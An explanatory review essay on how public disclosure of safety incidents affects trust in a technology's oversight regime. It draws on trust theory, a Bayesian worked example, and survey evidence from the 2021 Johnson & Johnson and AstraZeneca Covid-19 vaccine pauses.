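# How disclosing safety incidents affects public trust in a technology's oversight regime

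## What it means to trust an oversight regime, and what an incident can tell the public

Governments and companies sometimes announce that a technology has gone wrong. For example, a medicines agency warns that a vaccine may cause blood clots, or a robotaxi company reports that one of its cars has hit a pedestrian. An event is an *incident* if the technology caused harm or broke a safety limit, and a *near miss* if it could have caused harm but did not. Most risky technologies have an *oversight regime*, meaning the laws, regulators, reporting systems and investigators that are meant to detect and correct harms. When people hear of an incident, they learn that the technology can fail, and they also learn something about whether anyone is monitoring it.

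Suppose a city's transport regulator announces that driverless taxis twice failed to stop for a school bus. Nobody was hurt, and the operator must keep its cars away from schools until it has fixed the software. One parent decides that the cars are dangerous. Another decides that somebody competent is checking them. A third concludes both, and so stops taking the taxis but trusts the regulator more. A pollster who asks the third parent "do you trust driverless taxis?" will record the loss of trust in the taxis but miss the increased trust in the regulator.

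### Four things that studies run together

| What a study can measure | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Trust in the product | Are these cars safe? |
| Trust in the operator (whoever makes, runs or delivers the product) | Does the company take care, and does it tell the truth? |
| Trust in the oversight regime | If the cars were dangerous, would the authorities find out and act? |
| Willingness to use the product | Would you take one tonight? |

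Vaccine researchers already make a similar distinction. *Mistrust and Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories*, an article on Covid-19 vaccination, separates trust in the product from trust in the provider, such as a doctor, and from trust in the policymakers behind both. The World Health Organization's expert group on immunization combines much the same parts under the term "vaccine confidence". According to *Saint Google, now we have information!*, a study of maternal vaccination in Mexico, the term covers trust in the vaccine, in the system that delivers it and in the people who decide that it is needed. Combining the parts can hide a loss of trust, because the total can stay flat when one part falls and another rises, as happened with the third parent.

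Trust in AI also has separate parts. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and argued that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators are "not interchangeable". They write that some people might approve of AI because they trust institutions to govern it well, while others might approve because they distrust the officials and experts now in charge and hope a machine will do better. These two groups cannot be distinguished in their survey data, but if the second is common, approval of AI may even go with distrust of the regime that oversees it.

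Researchers also cannot infer people's trust in a particular regime from their trust in the state. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that Danes have high trust in public institutions but only moderate trust in AI. It also cites a cross-national model from KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which the strongest predictor of trust in AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, was confidence in the organisations developing it together with a belief that the regulation is adequate. This predictor is specific to AI governance, but it combines views of the operator with views of the regime, so the 0.62 cannot be attributed to either alone.

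Willingness to use a product is less closely related to the other three than it seems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of how people work with machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. They may miss out on a vaccine they trust because they never find time for the appointment, or take one they distrust because an employer insists. Uptake figures are therefore weak evidence about trust, and even weaker evidence about trust in the regulator.

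Researchers may need to measure distrust separately from trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 participants trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and had them fill in the field's most common trust questionnaire. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale running from one to the other, so a person could in principle score high on both. A disclosure could make people both more confident in a regulator and more wary of it, and a single question about how much they trust it would not detect that.

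### Warranted trust and calibrated trust

*Trustworthiness* is how competent, honest and reliable a body is, whatever people think of it. It is much harder to measure than trust because, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill explains in her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to get anywhere. In 2007, Ipsos MORI found that 90% of Britons trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but the poll didn't measure how truthful either group was.

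*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines *warranted trust* as trust that is caused by trustworthiness and would fall if trustworthiness fell. In this account, a person always trusts a system to keep some "contract", a stated behaviour such as making correct predictions, and the system's trustworthiness is its ability to keep that contract. A user who trusts a prediction tool because its screens look polished has unwarranted trust, even while the tool works. Polished screens and good predictions often go together, since a large budget pays for both, but if someone ruined the predictions and left the screens alone, this user would go on trusting the tool. The paper proposes measuring trust, changing the system's real trustworthiness, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

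Jacovi and colleagues confined the definition to trust in AI systems and held that it does not apply to trust between people, where someone capable and well-meaning can still let you down through bad luck. Regulators are people, so applying the test to them goes beyond what the paper claims. It still seems reasonable, because the contract is easy to write down (find serious harms and act on them) and the thought experiment is easy to run. If an agency lost half its inspectors, or sat on bad reports for a year, and public trust did not change even as the consequences came out, then that trust would rest on something other than the agency's work. Researchers can't deliberately weaken a real agency to test this, so they have to use descriptions of invented agencies or real changes that they did not control.

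*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches trustworthiness. Lee and See's review plots trust against trustworthiness and shows calibrated trust as a diagonal line. Trust above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust below the line is distrust, which leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The review adds two measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when trustworthiness changes. Specificity is whether people distinguish one function, or one period, from another. If the public gives its drug regulator the same middling score in good years and scandalous ones, its trust has poor resolution, though the average score may be about right.

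Calibration concerns the level of trust and warrant concerns its cause, though some writers treat them as the same. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose a regulator deserves trust of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people give it 0.6 because they like its director on television. Their trust is calibrated but not warranted. If new management makes the regulator worse the next year while the director stays on television, trust remains at 0.6 and is no longer calibrated. Trust can also be warranted but not calibrated, as when people respond to the regulator's real record but start with so much trust that they still end up trusting it too much.

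On either definition, more trust is not always better. O'Neill gives the examples of investors who trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine and so exposed children to measles. In the abstract for their 2025 ECPR conference panel, *Worthy of Trust?*, the political scientists Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti similarly criticise research in their own field on which "levers" raise trust in AI without regard to whether the systems deserve it.

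Blind trust may also make an overseer worse. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, built a game with users, AI developers and regulators, in which players copy whoever is earning more. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI. Let *x* be the share of users who trust and *y* the share of developers who obey the rules; let *c* be the regulator's cost of writing rules and catching violations, and *v* the cost of punishing a violator. What a regulator gains by doing the job properly, compared with cutting corners, is then

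−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

which is negative whatever *x* and *y* are. Users adopt or stay away without looking at the regulator, so good work only costs money. Now let users see each regulator's record and refuse to adopt when it is bad. Regulators who cut corners lose their funding, *b*, and in the case where all developers comply the gain becomes *bx* − *c*. Good work pays as long as enough users respond to it and it does not cost too much.

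*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models AI users and developers, and defines trust as users checking less often. In the model, safe AI spreads widely only where penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can still check occasionally.

These models use no data, and one assumption in the first is doubtful because many regulators get their budget from a legislature whether or not anyone uses the product, so public disapproval affects them slowly, if at all. The mechanism is still plausible. It depends on users having an accurate record of how the regulator performs, and disclosed incidents are a large part of that record.

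### Relying on institutions

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, base their theory of public trust in AI on the fact that few people can check a system themselves. Members of the public lack the expertise, and often do not know that they are dealing with AI. Much of the time they do not decide whether to adopt a system, because a bank or an employer uses it on them. Knowles and Richards argue that most theories instead describe a user who examines a particular system, weighs the risk and makes that decision.

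Knowles and Richards argue that people can trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", by which they mean the wider arrangement of rules, auditors and sanctions that makes companies behave, not the companies themselves. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say such an arrangement needs a shared language for what counts as trustworthy, norms backed by visible penalties, and people with the power to enforce them. The public infers whether these are in place from the conduct of the institution's representatives, which sociologists call facework. Ordinary people judge aircraft and bridges the same way, since they cannot inspect them themselves.

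The theory predicts that officials and companies will build trust if they openly acknowledge that they have found a harmful AI system and discontinued it, because people see that somebody is in control. Hiding bad systems will erode trust. But Knowles and Richards also write that if people see the AI systems in use as untrustworthy, the institution has failed to regulate. The same announcement can therefore be evidence of control or of failure, since it shows that a regulator caught a dangerous system but also that the system got far enough to be caught. The paper is theoretical and has no data on which conclusion people draw.

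An agency can also present itself well without overseeing well, since even a lax agency can hold a press conference. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) points out that users of AI products never observe trustworthiness directly and have to judge by cues. It recommends "expensive" cues, which require some sacrifice from the sender and so are harder for impostors to produce. *Self-disclosure*, in which the responsible body reports an incident before anyone else does, looks like such a cue, since the body invites criticism it might have escaped. How strongly it indicates good oversight depends on how much more often good overseers do it than bad ones.

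### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a reader thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a technology's overseer is vigilant and a 0.4 chance that it is lax. A problem then occurs, and either the overseer discloses it, a journalist or whistleblower exposes it, or nothing comes out. The reader expects the two kinds of overseer to differ as follows.

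| What happens | Chance if vigilant | Chance if lax | Belief that the overseer is vigilant, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Exposure by others | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Silence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.43 |

For the first result, we multiply each starting belief by the chance of disclosure under that type of overseer. This gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for a vigilant overseer and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for a lax one, so the total chance of disclosure is 0.60. After disclosure, the probability that the overseer is vigilant is therefore 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.06 ÷ 0.26 = 0.23 after exposure and 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43 after silence.

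The figure for silence assumes that the reader has some reason, perhaps a rumour, to believe there was a problem. A reader who thought it only an even chance that anything had gone wrong would drop from 0.60 to just 0.58. (Experimenters have tested how real people read silence, and people need not follow Bayes.)

The three results, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6, which is where the reader started. The average would match the starting value for any set of probabilities. A reader who understands how overseers behave can therefore expect to be better informed after a disclosure but has no reason to expect in advance to be more trusting. Disclosure can raise warranted trust on average only by making overseers more vigilant.

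A second reader starts with a 0.2 probability that the overseers are vigilant, and thinks that vigilant overseers disclose with probability 0.3 and lax ones with probability 0.5. After the same announcement, this reader's belief that the overseers are vigilant falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.40), or about 0.13. It falls because the reader thinks lax overseers are more likely to disclose, not because the starting point is low. With the first reader's view of who discloses, the second reader's belief would have risen from 0.2 to 0.40.

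The second view can be reasonable, though it may sound cynical. Perhaps serious problems occur in one year out of five under vigilant overseers and three out of five under lax ones, because lax ones prevent less. Multiplying by the chance that a problem is self-disclosed, the chance of a self-disclosure in any given year is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under vigilant overseers and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 under lax ones. On these figures, the announcement should lower even the first reader's probability that the overseers are vigilant, from 0.60 to 0.57. Two sensible people can therefore change their views in opposite directions after the same news. Similarly, when officials paused a Covid-19 vaccine in April 2021, Americans who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, reacted differently from those who did not.

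These calculations apply only to trust in the overseer. The probability that the vaccine or the taxi is safe has to be estimated separately, from its own starting point and evidence. The first reader's trust in the overseer may well rise from 0.60 to 0.80 while they become less sure of the product.

### When disclosure happens

The example treats disclosure as one event. In practice officials can speak at several points, and what the public can learn differs at each.

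1. A *safety signal* is early evidence that a product may cause a harm, before anyone has confirmed the link or ruled it out. Officials who publish at this point show that they are looking. They usually cannot say how large the risk is, and a bare count of cases means little without the *denominator*, the number of doses, miles or tasks among which the cases occurred.
2. A *pause* is a temporary halt in the use of the product while investigators look into the signal. It shows that the overseer has the power to stop things and will use it, at a price to everyone who wanted the product in the meantime.
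3. During the *investigation* officials may publish interim findings or say nothing for months.
4. The *closing decision* is the published finding that ends the investigation and says what will change. Only here can people compare the alarm with the facts.
5. A *later correction* revises that finding when new evidence arrives or when the first account proves incomplete. Readers may take it as honesty or as proof that the earlier statement was wrong, and it matters a good deal who found the error.

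Not every case passes through all five stages. The public never hears of a closing decision for some pauses, and an outsider can break the story at any point, which turns a would-be self-disclosure into an exposure. The stage also affects what a poll can show. People polled in the week of a pause know that something may be wrong and that officials have acted, but not yet whether the officials were right. They can reasonably answer the same question differently after the closing decision, even if the overseer has done nothing wrong in between.

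## The Johnson and Johnson vaccine pause in the United States, April 2021

The Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine went through all five of these stages in the United States between April 2021 and May 2022. Pollsters were already surveying Americans about vaccines every week, so there are figures from before, during and after the pause. Nearly all of these figures measure trust in vaccines or willingness to take one. One study also included questions about *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of medicines and vaccines for harms after approval, so it comes closest to measuring trust in the oversight regime.

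### Ten days in April

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Johnson and Johnson vaccine for emergency use on 27 February 2021. It required one dose, while the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines required two, so many local health programmes used it for people they might not be able to reach again, such as homeless people.

On 13 April the FDA and the CDC announced that six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare and severe blood clot in the brain, together with a shortage of platelets, within two weeks of vaccination. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported that more than 6.8 million doses had been given and recommended a pause "out of an abundance of caution". The agencies also wanted time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, may be dangerous for this kind.

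The CDC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, met the next day but postponed a vote until they had more data (The Washington Times, 2021). By their next meeting, on 23 April, physicians at the two agencies had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal. The count had risen from six partly because a wider case definition now included clots elsewhere in the body if platelets were low.

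*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee weighed these cases against Covid-19. Using a model, the CDC estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths in six months, against 26 expected clotting cases. The balance was much closer for women under 50, for whom a million doses would prevent six Covid deaths over the following month, against seven expected clotting cases. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume for all adults, and the four dissenters wanted stronger wording about the risk to younger women. The agencies lifted the pause the same day and added a warning to the vaccine's fact sheets.

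More cases came in over the following months, and officials revised their decision twice.

| Date | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Doses (millions) | Cases per million doses | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2021 | 6 | not stated | 6.8 | 0.9 | Paused the vaccine |
| 23 April 2021 | 15 | 3 | 8.0 | 1.9 | Resumed it with a warning |
| 16 December 2021 | 54 | 8 | 14.1 | 3.8 | Recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines instead |
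| 5 May 2022 | 60 | 9 | 18.6 | 3.2 | Restricted it to adults who could not get, or would not take, another vaccine |

The two April rates and the last dose total were calculated by division. The December figures are from Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, and the May figures are from Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*. In June 2023 the FDA revoked the authorisation at the company's request. According to the FDA's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine* page, the last lots bought by the government had expired and there was no demand for new ones.

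### Trust in this vaccine and in the others

Demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell sharply after regulators announced the pause. A SurveyMonkey poll, run with a team of Boston epidemiologists, surveyed more than 40,000 people a week. Among unvaccinated adults who wanted a vaccine, the share willing to take Johnson & Johnson's fell from 47% the day before the announcement to 19% about a week later. Willingness to take Pfizer or Moderna held steady or rose slightly. In YouGov polls, the share of people who called the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell from 52% before the announcement to 37% after it, while the figures for the other two stayed near 60%.

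In the terms of Lee and See's review, this trust had good specificity between products, because people lost confidence in the vaccine with the clotting cases but not in the others. They didn't distinguish much between patients. Every case known at the time since the vaccine's authorisation was in a woman, yet willingness dropped about as much among men. That looked like an overreaction in April, but by the end of August, 17 of the 54 confirmed cases were in men.

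Willingness to get any COVID-19 vaccine hardly changed. The COVID States Project, a polling group from four universities, surveyed more than 18,750 people from 1 to 26 April. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that the share of respondents in the two categories most favourable to vaccination was 70% before the pause, 69% during it and 70% after it. The group also resurveyed 1,143 people who had been unvaccinated before the pause, so a change in who answered could not hide a change of mind. They had moved slightly towards vaccination, which the COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* attributes largely to hesitant people who had since been vaccinated. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, a follow-up using multivariate regression,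 again found no evidence of an effect on intentions.

Larger surveys also found little or no lasting change in overall vaccine hesitancy. *Vaccine Hesitancy and the J&J Vaccine Suspension* (Reinhart, 2021) used 1.5 million responses from Facebook users and found that acceptance dipped by about one percentage point for a few days. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in the trend of hesitancy in a Census Bureau survey, but did find that people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness.

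That last finding may partly reflect a change in who was still hesitant. As keen people got vaccinated, those who remained unvaccinated were on average more sceptical in general. In Reinhart's data, the share of unvaccinated people who cited side effects rose from 22% to 29%, but the share who said they did not need a vaccine also rose, from 16% to 20%, which a clotting scare is unlikely to explain. Concern about side effects and distrust of the vaccines rose most, so the pause probably did contribute to hesitancy.

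Jeffrey Zients, the White House coronavirus coordinator, told CNN in May that confidence in the vaccines had increased after the pause. Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, checked this claim for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and rated it half true. Hesitancy in YouGov's polls fell from 40% in early April to 32% in early May, but millions of people were getting vaccinated over those weeks anyway.

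None of these figures measures trust in the regulators. The closest comes from a poll reported by Axios (2021), in which 91% of respondents had heard of the pause and 88% of those called it a responsible decision. Republicans were almost as likely to approve as Democrats. But people can approve of one decision without believing that the same officials would catch the next problem.

### Asking about the monitoring system itself

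Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) studied the question more directly in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*. They recruited participants through RIWI, a polling company that owns hundreds of thousands of disused web addresses and invites whoever lands on one to answer a survey. Their first survey, on vaccination plans, ran from 30 March to 1 May and had 78,697 participants. The second, on the pause, ran from 30 April to 13 May and had 34,284.

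The researchers pooled the two surveys to track hesitancy among 56,193 unvaccinated people. They counted people as hesitant if they planned to wait or would probably or definitely refuse. They then fitted a separate straight line to each period and tested whether the slope changed (an interrupted time series analysis). Hesitancy rose by 0.7 percentage points per day before the pause and 0.4 points per day during it, and did not rise after it. The slowdown during the pause could easily be chance (p = 0.10), but the one after it probably was not (p = 0.01).

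The unvaccinated share of the sample shrank throughout, from 68.0% before the pause to 64.1% during it and 61.1% afterwards, as willing people got vaccinated. The trend in hesitancy among the unvaccinated is therefore not good evidence that the pause, or even its end, reassured people. In Salmon and colleagues' counts, hesitant people made up about 62%, 67% and 66% of the unvaccinated in the three periods. As a rough correction, multiplying these figures by the unvaccinated share gives 42%, 43% and 40% of everyone surveyed, which is nearly flat, like the COVID States result. The levelling-off also coincides with the switch to the second survey, whose respondents differed from the first survey's in race and region.

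The result for Latino, Asian and Native American respondents is harder to explain this way. Their hesitancy had been falling before the pause, rose during it and then levelled off, so the pause may have done some temporary damage among these groups.

In the second survey, respondents read a short description of the clotting problem and then reported whether it had changed their trust in the vaccine safety monitoring system. Trust increased for 33.9% and did not change for 40.1%, leaving about a quarter whose trust fell. The answers depended heavily on whether people trusted the CDC.

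| | Trust in the monitoring system rose | Trust in the monitoring system fell |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who trusted the CDC | 46.6% | 13.3% |
| Respondents who did not | 19.1% | 51.6% |

The same division appeared in willingness to take a different Covid-19 vaccine. Among unvaccinated people who trusted the CDC, 44.4% said the pause made them more willing and 22.4% said it made them less willing. Among those who did not trust it, 12.7% said more willing and 63.8% said less. Both groups may have been reasoning sensibly, like the two readers in the Bayes' rule example.

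Salmon and colleagues conclude that the pause increased confidence in the safety system. In their data, the share of participants who gained confidence was about eight percentage points larger than the share who lost it, but this evidence has several limitations. Only 5.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the second survey accepted it. The study had no control group, such as similar people who had not heard of the pause. Participants had also just read the researchers' summary, and they answered a week or more after the agencies had declared the vaccine safe to use again. Their answers may therefore not reflect how the news itself affected people in April.

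More seriously, nobody measured trust in the monitoring system before the pause, so respondents had to report their own change of mind, which people do not do very well. In the same survey, 43.1% of the unvaccinated said the pause had made them less willing to take Pfizer or Moderna, yet every large survey of intentions shows little or no lasting fall. Perhaps many were describing an attitude they already held, or perhaps their willingness was already low and fell further without changing their plans. The reported gains in trust could be inflated in the same way. The survey also measured trust in the CDC after the pause, so anyone who stopped trusting the agency because of it would appear in the bottom row of the table, as though they had distrusted it all along.

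The 33.9% figure is weak evidence that the pause raised trust in the regime overall. The split is better evidence that the pause affected people's trust differently, though it may exaggerate how much their earlier views shaped their reactions.

### "A small number of reports"

People's reactions to the pause also depended on what they thought had happened. For *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) showed the CDC's web page about the pause to two groups of unvaccinated adults between 19 and 23 April. One group was 271 people with neutral or negative feelings about Covid-19 vaccines, and the other was 286 people from the unvaccinated more generally. The page mentioned "a small number of reports" of the clots, and they asked readers to guess the number.

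The announcement was based on six cases, but 69.4% of the first group and 46.5% of the second guessed 100 or more (58% overall). Many also thought at least ten people had died (64.9% and 44.8%). Careless reading doesn't explain these guesses, since the typical participant answered six of seven comprehension questions correctly and about 85% called the page clear and easy to read.

This failure was avoidable, because the agencies had published the numbers of both cases and doses on 13 April. Six cases in 6.8 million doses is less than one in a million, while 100 would be about 15 in a million. Nearly half of each group said the pause had reduced their confidence in the vaccine's safety, and some of them were presumably reacting to a risk many times larger than the one officials had found. The error could also damage trust in the regulator, since an agency that waits for 100 cases looks much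 slower than one that acts after six.

Mishra and Dexter asked people to compare their view with the one they would have held without the pause. They used this counterfactual format because it is less prone to overstating shifts. About three quarters reported no change in their intention to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. The respondents were a convenience sample of online survey-takers, so the percentages may not hold for the country. However, the general public would probably not be much better at inferring that "a small number" of cases meant six.

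### Whether the system worked

When the agencies lifted the pause, the acting head of the FDA, Janet Woodcock, called it "an example of our extensive safety monitoring" working as designed. The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, also said the safety systems were working. If they were right, people who trusted the regime more after the pause had a good reason to do so.

The agencies did well to identify six cases among nearly seven million doses within about six weeks of the first injections. It helped that several European countries had suspended AstraZeneca's similar vaccine a month earlier. Johnson and Johnson's own trial could hardly have settled the matter. Farizo and colleagues record that one vaccinated participant developed this kind of clot, but at the rate officials later established, a trial with about 22,000 vaccinated people would usually contain no cases. The same monitoring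 system found other problems that summer, including heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

The agencies were less successful at measuring the risk. Oliver and colleagues found that 39 of the 54 people in the December count had received the vaccine before the pause, but officials knew of only 15 cases when they ended it. Some of the other 24 had probably not fallen ill yet, since symptoms took up to two weeks to appear. Even so, the overall rate turned out to be twice the April estimate, and the April warning described a danger mainly to women under 50, who made up just under half of the eventual cases. The agencies did state in the warning that they were still investigating the size of the risk.

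The claim is weakest on whether the remedy worked. Fifteen people who took the vaccine after the pause developed the syndrome and three died, a fatality rate of 20%, compared with 13% of patients vaccinated before it. With so few deaths, the difference could well be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that warning doctors about heparin should have brought. None of the patients who died had received heparin by drip, and Oliver and colleagues think the worst cases progressed too fast to treat. The warning also did not reach everyone. In a follow-up survey that Salmon and colleagues mention, 17.5% of 1,845 people vaccinated after the pause said nobody had told them about the risk.

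The later restrictions do not show that resuming was a mistake, because vaccines were scarce in April 2021 and the realistic alternative for many people was no vaccine. By December the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were plentiful, so a rare but often severe side effect was no longer worth accepting. The pause was good evidence that American regulators could notice a rare harm quickly and would act on it in public, but much weaker evidence that they knew how big the harm was or could prevent it. A rise in trust would be warranted if it reflected that difference, but a single question about "the vaccine safety monitoring system" cannot show whether it did. Salmon and colleagues also stopped collecting answers in May 2021, seven months before officials published the higher rate.

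*So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a later review of 12 studies of the American and European pauses on the science blog Absolutely Maybe, found too little research on trust in regulators to draw any conclusion. A more recent American case would have been a good test. In May 2025 the FDA and CDC recommended a pause in giving Ixchiq, a vaccine against mosquito-borne chikungunya, to people aged 60 and over. The FDA lifted the pause on 6 August with stronger warnings, then suspended the vaccine's licence on 22 August, citing a death from brain inflammation that it attributed directly to the vaccine (FDA, 2025). Reversing its decision after 16 days might have made the agency look vigilant or erratic. No study appears to have measured which impression the public formed, or whether enough people had heard of the vaccine for it to matter.

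## The AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions in Europe, March 2021

A month before the American pause, about 20 European countries stopped giving the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine because of the same kind of blood clot. Other European countries had the same evidence but kept using it, so researchers could compare people in countries that had suspended the vaccine with people in countries that had not. This comparison was impossible in the United States. Estimates of the effect on public confidence range from no damage to a collapse, mostly because the studies measured different things at different times.

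### From the first suspension to the vaccine's withdrawal

Austria suspended one batch of the vaccine on 7 March 2021. On 11 March, Denmark, Norway and Iceland became the first countries to suspend it entirely (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021, *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*). Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed within days. By 16 March, 17 of the 27 EU member states had suspended it (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022, *Information and vaccine hesitancy*).

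The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the whole European Union, but each government decides how to use them. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) reports the EMA's initial statement that 30 cases of blood clots among about 5 million vaccinated people were no more than one would see in the general population. The statement was true, but it counted clots of every kind. A rare and dangerous kind can become much more common while barely changing the total.

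The European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), published on 18 March, reported that the 20 million people vaccinated in Britain and the European Economic Area had suffered fewer clots overall than expected. But when the agency looked at rare kinds of clot separately, it found that 12 people under 50 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, compared with about 1.35 normally expected. It said a link with the vaccine was not proven but possible, and concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks. SHINE's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine benefits outweigh risks* quotes the agency's director, Emer Cooke, as telling the press conference that "this is a safe and effective vaccine", though she added that the agency could not definitively rule out a link. *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi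 and Verheyden, 2022) counts 18 governments that had suspended the vaccine, 15 of which reinstated it within hours.

The statement therefore brought most of the suspensions to an end, while Japan's suspended HPV vaccine recommendation went years without a comparable decision. The EMA had called its review preliminary and went on collecting cases. On 7 April the EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) announced a possible link between the vaccine and the clots after a review of 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people. A week later the EMA's *COVID-19 vaccine safety update* (2021) listed the clots as a confirmed side effect. On 23 April the EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine: benefits and risks in context* put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 and showed that the benefits grew with age and with the local infection rate.

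Governments then changed their advice again. Jain and Lorgelly list 12 countries that restricted the vaccine to older people from early April. Several countries had approved it for people over 65 only in the week ending 7 March, Protothema reported. Within about two months, Germany and France went from restricting the vaccine to younger people to restricting it to older people. By 23 April, Denmark was the only country to have abandoned the vaccine entirely, according to DW. The European Commission withdrew the vaccine's authorisation on 27 March 2024 at the request of AstraZeneca, which had decided to stop selling it for commercial reasons, the only explanation given in the European Medicines Agency's *Vaxzevria* (2024).

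### Different decisions on the same evidence

The suspensions can be studied as a natural experiment, in which researchers estimate the effect of a treatment by comparing similar people who were treated differently for reasons unrelated to research. European governments had all seen the same case reports and the same advice from the European Medicines Agency, but more than a third of EU members never suspended the vaccine. If opinion shifted more in the suspending countries over the same few weeks, the suspensions probably contributed.

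Jain and Lorgelly found that countries that paused the vaccine were richer and more democratic on average than those that did not. In the survey that Agosti and colleagues used, people in suspending countries rated their trust in government at 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.5 elsewhere. These differences matter only if opinion in the two groups would have diverged even without the suspensions, which researchers can partly check by comparing earlier trends.

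A more basic limit is that people in every country heard about the clots, so the comparison can show only the effect of suspending a vaccine already under public suspicion. It can't measure the effect of disclosing the clots, because there was no comparable country where the public did not know about them.

### Trust in AstraZeneca and in the other vaccines

YouGov polls give the clearest evidence of trust in the vaccine itself. *Europeans now see AstraZeneca vaccine as unsafe, following blood clots scare* (Smith, 2021) compares the shares of people who called the vaccine safe in late February and in mid-March.

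| Country | Suspended the vaccine? | Called it safe, February | Called it safe, March | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | 43% | 32% | −11 |
| France | Yes | 33% | 23% | −10 |
| Italy | Yes | 54% | 36% | −18 |
| Spain | Yes | 59% | 38% | −21 |
| Britain | No | 81% | 77% | −4 |

In February, France was the only one of these countries where more people called the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe. By March, the same was true of Germany, Italy and Spain. Ratings of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not change, so there was no *spillover*, meaning a loss of trust that spreads from one product to similar products or to the whole regime. A month later, Americans also confined their doubts to one vaccine.

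Britain's fall may have been small for reasons other than its decision not to suspend the vaccine. The vaccine came from Oxford, and about 11 million people in Britain had already had it. The second round of polling ran from 12 to 18 March, the day of the EMA's statement, so it recorded opinion at the height of the alarm. The fall may have been smaller a few weeks later.

### Willingness to get any vaccine

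Agosti and colleagues analysed an online survey by Eurofound, an EU agency. Their sample was 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries who responded between 12 February and 28 March, and they counted people as hesitant if they were rather or very unlikely to get vaccinated. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compared the change in hesitancy in countries that suspended the vaccine with the change in countries that did not, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. After the suspensions, hesitancy rose by 6.8 percentage points more in the countries that suspended (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.5). This is a considerable rise, given that about 23% of the whole sample was hesitant.

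The estimate fell to 5.3 points when the researchers adjusted for people's trust in institutions and their experience of Covid-19. This could be an underestimate. If the suspensions made people hesitant by reducing their trust in their governments, then adjusting for trust removes part of the suspensions' effect.

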